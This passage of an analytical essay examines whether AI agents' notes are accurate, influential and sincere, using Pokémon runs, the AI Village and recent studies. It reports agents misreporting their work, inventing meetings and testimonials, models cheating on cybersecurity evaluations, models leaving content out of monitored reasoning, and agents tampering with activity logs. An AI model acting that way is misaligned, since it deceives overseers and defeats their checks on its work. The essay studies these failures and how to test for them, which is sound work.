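Weak spatial reasoning is harder to separate from bad notes. Karten and colleagues found that agents playing Pokémon Emerald had trouble working out where they were and judging distances. Coding agents such as Claude Code often made wrong assumptions about how far they had got in the game, much as Claude did at Mt. Moon. These agents had only their context window for memory, so an agent can evidently lose track of its progress without a false entry in a notes file. Some of Claude's entries may have recorded a confusion that already existed, though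 they could still have prolonged it.

Changes to the harness make runs hard to compare, and so does chance. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes to reach the same point with the same harness and notes system. Since times can vary more than threefold without any change in setup, Claude's faster second crossing of Mt. Moon and Gemini's faster second run seem to be weak evidence about memory.

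Knowledge from training can cause an error that the notes only preserve, as with the Tea and perhaps Claude's search for an open road to Cerulean City. But this kind of failure does not require memorised knowledge, because agents also recorded false beliefs on the island, which was new to the models.

Agreement among agents is the main rival explanation in the Village. Kozobarich compares the Village to an experiment on the "Mandela effect", a false memory shared by many people. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions, with groups of agents arguing for a wrong answer. Each model was tested first during the conversation and then separately, after it had condensed the conversation into a summary of its beliefs.

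Group pressure misled every model, but the summaries usually weakened its effect. With ordinary groups, GPT-5 abandoned 27.42% of its correct answers during the conversation but only 2.96% when it relied on its summary. The rate fell for 12 of the 13 models and rose for Llama 3.1 8B, from 61.69% to 85.13%. The study also tested groups with assigned roles, such as a false expert, but its post-summary results for those groups are less reliable because GPT-5's total error rate is far higher than the sum of its baseline errors and abandoned answers.

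If the Village works the same way, the contact list may have persisted more because of the continuing chat than because of the agents' memories. But Xu and colleagues asked the models about facts they could already know, whereas an agent that left the Village conversation had no prior knowledge of o3's contacts to fall back on.

### What the public runs leave out

The Village has one instance of each model, with one accumulated memory. Tekofsky reports that while the agents were selling merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded repeated faults in its software and came to expect its next misclick to be another fault. She asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same habit. Running several copies with blank notes and several with Gemini's notes would answer that.

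The organisers tested o3 with a fresh memory and also ran a few Village goals with a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole group. Tekofsky doesn't say whether any of these agents had to plan the event with the contact list. Andon Labs' replays of Luna's decisions are closer to the test we need, but they began only after Luna had made its mistakes.

A note's effect also depends on when the agent sees it. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) describes experiments that insert a helpful, misleading or unrelated note at the first decision, at every decision, or only after the agent has begun. The experiments measure whether the note changes an action, whether the change lasts, and whether the agent recovers. Claude saw its knowledge base in every prompt, so a public run can't separate the effect of rereading a false entry from the effect of having believed it once.

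Nobody has counted the correct notes either. A few false entries among thousands of correct ones could cause as long a delay as a knowledge base full of false ones. Most correct notes probably drew no comment. We know of some successes, such as Claude Opus 4.5's route back to the Gold Teeth, because they solved a problem that viewers were already following.

Many harmless errors presumably went unreported. One island agent recorded that it could not place the rock, but it later tried from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to help it climb. Few people would have written about that if it had happened on a livestream, whereas an agent that spends dozens of hours in the same cave attracts an audience. Similarly, a shopkeeper agent that promises to deliver snacks in a blue blazer is more likely to make the news than one that records the wrong stock level.

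The public record therefore probably makes failures look longer and stranger than they usually are. It may also miss serious ones that leave nothing to watch. Claude Opus 4.6 may have deleted its description of the switches, for example, but we know of this only because one viewer happened to remember it.

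## What the episodes show about faithfulness

Calling an agent's notes unfaithful can imply that the agent knew they were wrong when it wrote them, which nobody has shown in most of these cases. The table covers the accuracy, fidelity to the record, influence and sincerity of five notes.

| Note | Accurate? | Matches the logs? | Influenced the agent? | Sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet had "cleared Mt. Moon" | No | No | Very probably | Probably |
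| Claudius had met Anthropic security | No | No | Probably | Unknown |
| Heifer's reply was "social proof" (Claude Opus 4.1) | No | Yes, as a record of what Sonnet 4.5 said | Probably | Probably |
| Collect Oak's Parcel (Claude Fable 5) | Yes | No, the game had not mentioned it | Unknown | Probably |
| Claude Code was "falsely claiming platform issues" | No | No, an organiser had explained the failure | Unknown | Unknown |

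Every row has clear answers on accuracy and fidelity because people could check the game, the chat or their own memory of events, but none has a firm answer on sincerity.

### Why a false note can be sincere

An agent that misreads the screen and records what it thinks it saw has written a false note in good faith. A viewer of Claude Opus 4.5's Pokémon run described the model mistaking a grey wall for an elevator after hours of looking for one. If the model had noted the elevator's position then, it would have made this kind of error.

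The best evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet believed it had crossed Mt. Moon is that it deleted route notes it still needed, then let its whole team faint at least eight times, which put it back where it had started. An agent that knew it was on the wrong side of the cave would have had no reason to do this.

The claims about Heifer helped the agents promote their tool and had no downside for them. An agent might have sent the same emails whether or not it believed the claims, so the emails are weak evidence of what it believed.

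### True or false, followed or ignored

An agent can follow or ignore a note whether the note is true or false, which gives four combinations.

| | The agent acted on it | The agent ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| True | Opus 4.5's route back to the Gold Teeth | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's entry on the eastern barrier |
| False | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's entries on Cerulean City | No clear public case |

The last cell is probably empty because such notes are hard to notice. If an agent writes that a door is locked and later walks through it, viewers see only the action. The nearest example comes from the simulated island, where one agent recorded that it couldn't place the rock and later placed it anyway.

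Suppose an auditor has only the notes to work out what the game world is like and what the agent will do next. The recorded route to the Gold Teeth would be a reliable guide to both. The auditor would correctly learn from the entry on the eastern barrier that there was no way through, but would wrongly expect Claude to stop trying. The Cerulean entries would mislead the auditor about the city but help explain why Claude kept searching the southern wall. A false note that the agent ignored would mislead the auditor about both the world and the agent.

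The auditor can't tell which kind of note they are reading. Confident wording doesn't help, since Claude ignored its own emphatic entry on the barrier. Coordinates help only if the auditor can check them against the logs or the game.

Even when an agent does what a true note recommends, the note may have made no difference. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested this with an agent that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background job switched a file between locked and unlocked and announced which file had changed, but not its new state. The agent could work out the state from the history, which always stayed in its prompt.

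When the small model Qwen3-8B had to act without reasoning first, keeping its earlier reasoning and replies in the prompt reduced its attempts to move or delete locked files from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions. When it reasoned before acting, the rate was 0.5 without the earlier text and zero with it. The earlier text made little difference in that case because the model could work out the answer again.

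Claude acted against its entry on the barrier, so the entry wasn't redundant in this way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents disregard condensed notes partly because models favour the immediate context over information retrieved from the past. If this applies to Claude, the wall on the screen may have influenced it more than the entry did.

### Limited ability or something else?

The case for a faithfulness problem starts with entries that don't match the logs. Claude recorded a crossing that it hadn't made, and Claudius recorded an invented meeting and then told staff about it. Tekofsky gives further examples of agents misreporting their work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported promoting its online shop by email and creating pages for it on Instagram and Google, but a fan pointed out that it had done neither. Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done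 only a fraction of them.

Many of these errors also made the agent look more successful than it was. If the agents were merely careless, we would expect them to understate their achievements about as often. But some agents did err the other way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was doing very well in an idle game but gave up because it thought the page was broken.

A consistent bias doesn't have to be deliberate. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' plans, actions and final reports in real sessions with developers. The reports moved closer to the plan as the work departed from it, although they didn't generally resemble the plan more than they resembled the work. An agent could produce this pattern by filling gaps in its account with what it had meant to do.

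Most of the Pokémon errors hurt the agent that made them, which supports limited ability as the explanation. Claude gained nothing by trapping itself in a cave, nor did Gemini by looking for an item that didn't exist. False claims in the Village also seemed to become rarer as models improved. Tekofsky found that the agents of late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those of early 2025, though she warns that the Village is not a controlled experiment.

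An experiment with hidden rules gives this explanation more direct support. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, points out that a note can be poor because the writer didn't understand the task, or because it understood but didn't write down what it knew. In ordinary work nobody can see what the writer knew. Liu therefore built 56 small text worlds whose rules formed a list of facts, so each note could be graded fact by fact. In one world, the player has to set two dials to match the signals on two lamps and press buttons in the right order.

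In one setup, a single agent played eight lives in a world and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. The last agents in these chains did about as well as the single agent had after roughly four lives. A human-approved note of the same length was enough for even the weakest model to succeed almost every time, so the length limit wasn't the main obstacle.

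Liu then let each writer read the full record of all the earlier lives before writing its 300 characters. In the worlds where the chains had lost the most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of a world's facts recorded correctly in the notes rose from 24% to 47%. Telling writers to record their evidence, or to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

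These results suggest that the writers left information out because they didn't have it. A writer that was withholding what it knew would have no reason to reveal twice as much when it could see more of the record. But the agents in these worlds had nothing to gain from a misleading note, unlike an agent promoting a product.

Limited ability therefore explains the Pokémon notes well, and also why three agents couldn't tell that o3's contact list was imaginary. It doesn't explain the outreach emails, because Opus 4.1 had correctly understood its own rejection and still wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". Pressure to write persuasively explains that claim better, but leaves open whether Opus knew it was false. Neither explanation easily fits Claudius's meeting. Inventing a meeting is more than a failure of understanding, but nobody has shown that Claudius knew it was inventing one.

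Greater ability may not make agents more candid either. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the rate of cheating didn't track capability. AISI thinks it depends more on how developers trained the model, and doesn't believe the models were trying to deceive anyone. When asked afterwards, the models both named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. If the same is true of notes, which is an inference, better models will make fewer mistakes in their notes but may still leave out things people would want to know.

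A note that contradicts the logs fails the test of fidelity whichever explanation is right, and it will mislead anyone who relies on it even if the agent meant well. The dispute over ability matters mainly for judging sincerity and choosing a remedy. An agent that lacks information needs better access to the record, as Liu's writers did, but one that exaggerates to persuade people needs different training or someone to check its claims.

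### Why written reasoning cannot settle sincerity

When an agent's written reasoning contains a plan to make something up, as in the AI Village's 64 cases, that is strong evidence that the agent was insincere. The absence of such a plan does not establish that the agent was sincere, because it may have left the plan out of its written reasoning.

Models are becoming better able to leave things out. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI warned in December that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

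One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down at all. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Making up a testimonial is presumably easier than solving either kind of problem, so the lack of written reasoning about it is weak evidence that the model did none.

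AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use without being told to.

The reasoning from the 2025 cases may be somewhat more trustworthy. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that tested how well 13 models could alter their reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. These included o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all appear in the Village cases, so those agents probably couldn't censor their reasoning reliably. But a model can leave out its reasons without trying to hide them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only recorded thought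 about the user numbers it invented was that they would show relevance.

The study didn't include any Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the Village by May 2026, and Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that it has more control over its reasoning than any other current model.

Training can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the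 model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's view that the model learned from the penalty to stop mentioning shortcuts.

The run was not part of any model that Google released. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google as saying that it also avoids training its models against the monitors that read their reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful for spotting problems.

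Applying these studies of reasoning to notes is a plausible inference, because a model produces both kinds of text in the same way. If a developer rewarded notes that looked tidy and successful, an agent might learn to leave out its failures. Knowing that someone will read the notes might have a similar effect. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching, so Andon Labs' practice of telling agents that their notes are private may be worth taking seriously.

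An agent's reasoning can still reveal a lot about why it acts. When Mouseli and Moayedi replaced an agent's reasoning with text written for a slightly different history, the agent acted on the new text even where its own history contradicted it. The reasoning therefore guided the action, at least in these small models. But the new text was wrong about what had happened, so reasoning that matches an agent's behaviour can't show that the agent's notes are true.

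### Three ways to test a note

#### Compare it with the logs

The Mt. Moon logs show that Claude wrote "cleared Mt. Moon" just after it had lost a battle and woken up on the side where it had entered. The entry didn't match the record, but the mismatch can't show whether Claude believed the entry or whether the entry changed what Claude did next.

The comparison can also reveal omissions, but it is harder to tell which ones matter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that the agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. From the report alone, another model could recover roughly a fifth of what the agent had done. Most of those omissions may be harmless, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. Reports omitted about the same proportion of actions in sessions where a person later had to correct the agent, so omitting many actions isn't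 in itself a sign of trouble.

Checking thousands of notes this way would require automation, which isn't yet reliable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge claims that simple rules couldn't match to the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. Of the 63 claims they found unsupported, the model had accepted 37. They therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents invent things. A person could still check the Village's 300 or so emails by hand.

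The logs also have to be kept where the agent can't alter them. 凤凰网 reports that, according to OpenAI, agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with their activity records. The agents were open about this in their reasoning, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that they had altered the reasoning.

#### Change it and watch what happens

A researcher would need a copy of the saved game and Claude's files from that moment to measure the influence of the "cleared Mt. Moon" entry. They could then run the same model several times with the entry and several times without it, since an agent can behave differently each time it faces the same situation. If Claude went back into the cave much sooner without the entry, that would be strong evidence that the entry had delayed its return.

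Mouseli and Moayedi ran a similar test with outdated notes. They took 75 situations in which Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then had the background job lock it. Without fresh reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when the prompt included its notes and in 10 when it didn't. With both the notes and fresh reasoning, it moved the file in 21. The outdated notes influenced the model even though the prompt also contained the announcement that should have corrected them.

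Zhao and colleagues call this kind of influence "experience faithfulness". They count an agent as faithful if changing its stored experience changes its behaviour, so an agent that blindly followed a false note would qualify. Their results therefore can't show whether the notes were honest or correct.

If changing a note doesn't change the agent's behavior, the result is also hard to interpret. The agent may have ignored the note, worked out the same thing again, or found the same belief somewhere else. If a researcher deleted "find Tea" from Gemini's goals but left the record of hours of searching in its summaries, Gemini might well have added the goal back.

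#### Compare it with the reasoning that came before it

This is the only test that bears directly on sincerity. If Claude had reasoned that it was probably still on the near side of Mt. Moon and then recorded the cave as cleared, the contradiction would be good evidence that it didn't believe its own note. Andon Labs found such a contradiction in an agent's answer to a person. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned that it mustn't invent names and then invented four. Nobody has published the reasoning that immediately preceded Claudius's note about the security meeting, so outsiders can't apply the test to that note.

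An agent may have forgotten its earlier doubts by the time it writes a note. If o3 reasoned on Monday that a name was a placeholder and recorded it as real on Thursday, the note would contradict the reasoning, but o3 might have forgotten that reasoning by then. The test therefore has to use the reasoning that was still in the agent's context window when it wrote the note. For an agent in the Village, that usually means the session that had just ended and whatever was in its memory at the time.
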